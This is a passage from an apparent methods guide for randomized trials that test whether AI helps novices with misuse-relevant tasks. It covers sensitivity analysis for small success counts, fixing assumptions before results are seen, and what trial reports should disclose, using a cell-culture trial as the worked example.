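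The result for all three core tasks changes from an apparent harm to an apparent doubling of success when three of the five control successes become failures. This is better evidence of how tiny the counts are than of how much rivalry matters, because it assumes that rivalry produced those three successes. In the cell-culture example, rivalry produced five of 42, or 12%. Removing 12% of the control successes on the core tasks would change the ratio only from 0.79 to 0.90. Even if the doubling (a ratio of 1.97) were right, its approximate 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 10, so the trial would still not establish that AI helped.

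Researchers should choose the range of assumptions before they see the results, using expectation surveys, pilot studies or added message groups where possible. Otherwise, they could keep changing the assumed number until the calculation gave the answer they wanted.

### What to report

Misuse trials often omit details of their tasks for security reasons, but most of the information that readers need to judge participants' reactions is harmless. A report should state:

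- what recruitment notices, consent forms, training and staff told participants about AI and the study's purpose, with the exact wording where possible;
- when participants learned their assignment, and which surveys came before and after it;
- what each arm thought the researchers expected, with the questions and their order;
- how much participants earned, and whether any bonus depended on attendance or results;
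- how many people in each arm dropped out, never started a task or stopped after a failure, including people who never succeeded;
- how many controls used AI or studied outside the trial, and how the researchers found out;
- the number of successes and participants in each arm, so that readers can do their own sensitivity calculation;
- whether the intended estimate includes the effects of participants' confidence in AI, and how large a reaction in each arm would change the conclusion.

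*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also provides a template for stating the main result, with the population, AI access, comparison, effect size and study period. In an open trial, researchers should add that participants knew their assignment. For example, Active Site would report that 69% of novices given mid-2025 models and 55% of those with only the internet succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks, and that participants knew whether they had AI.
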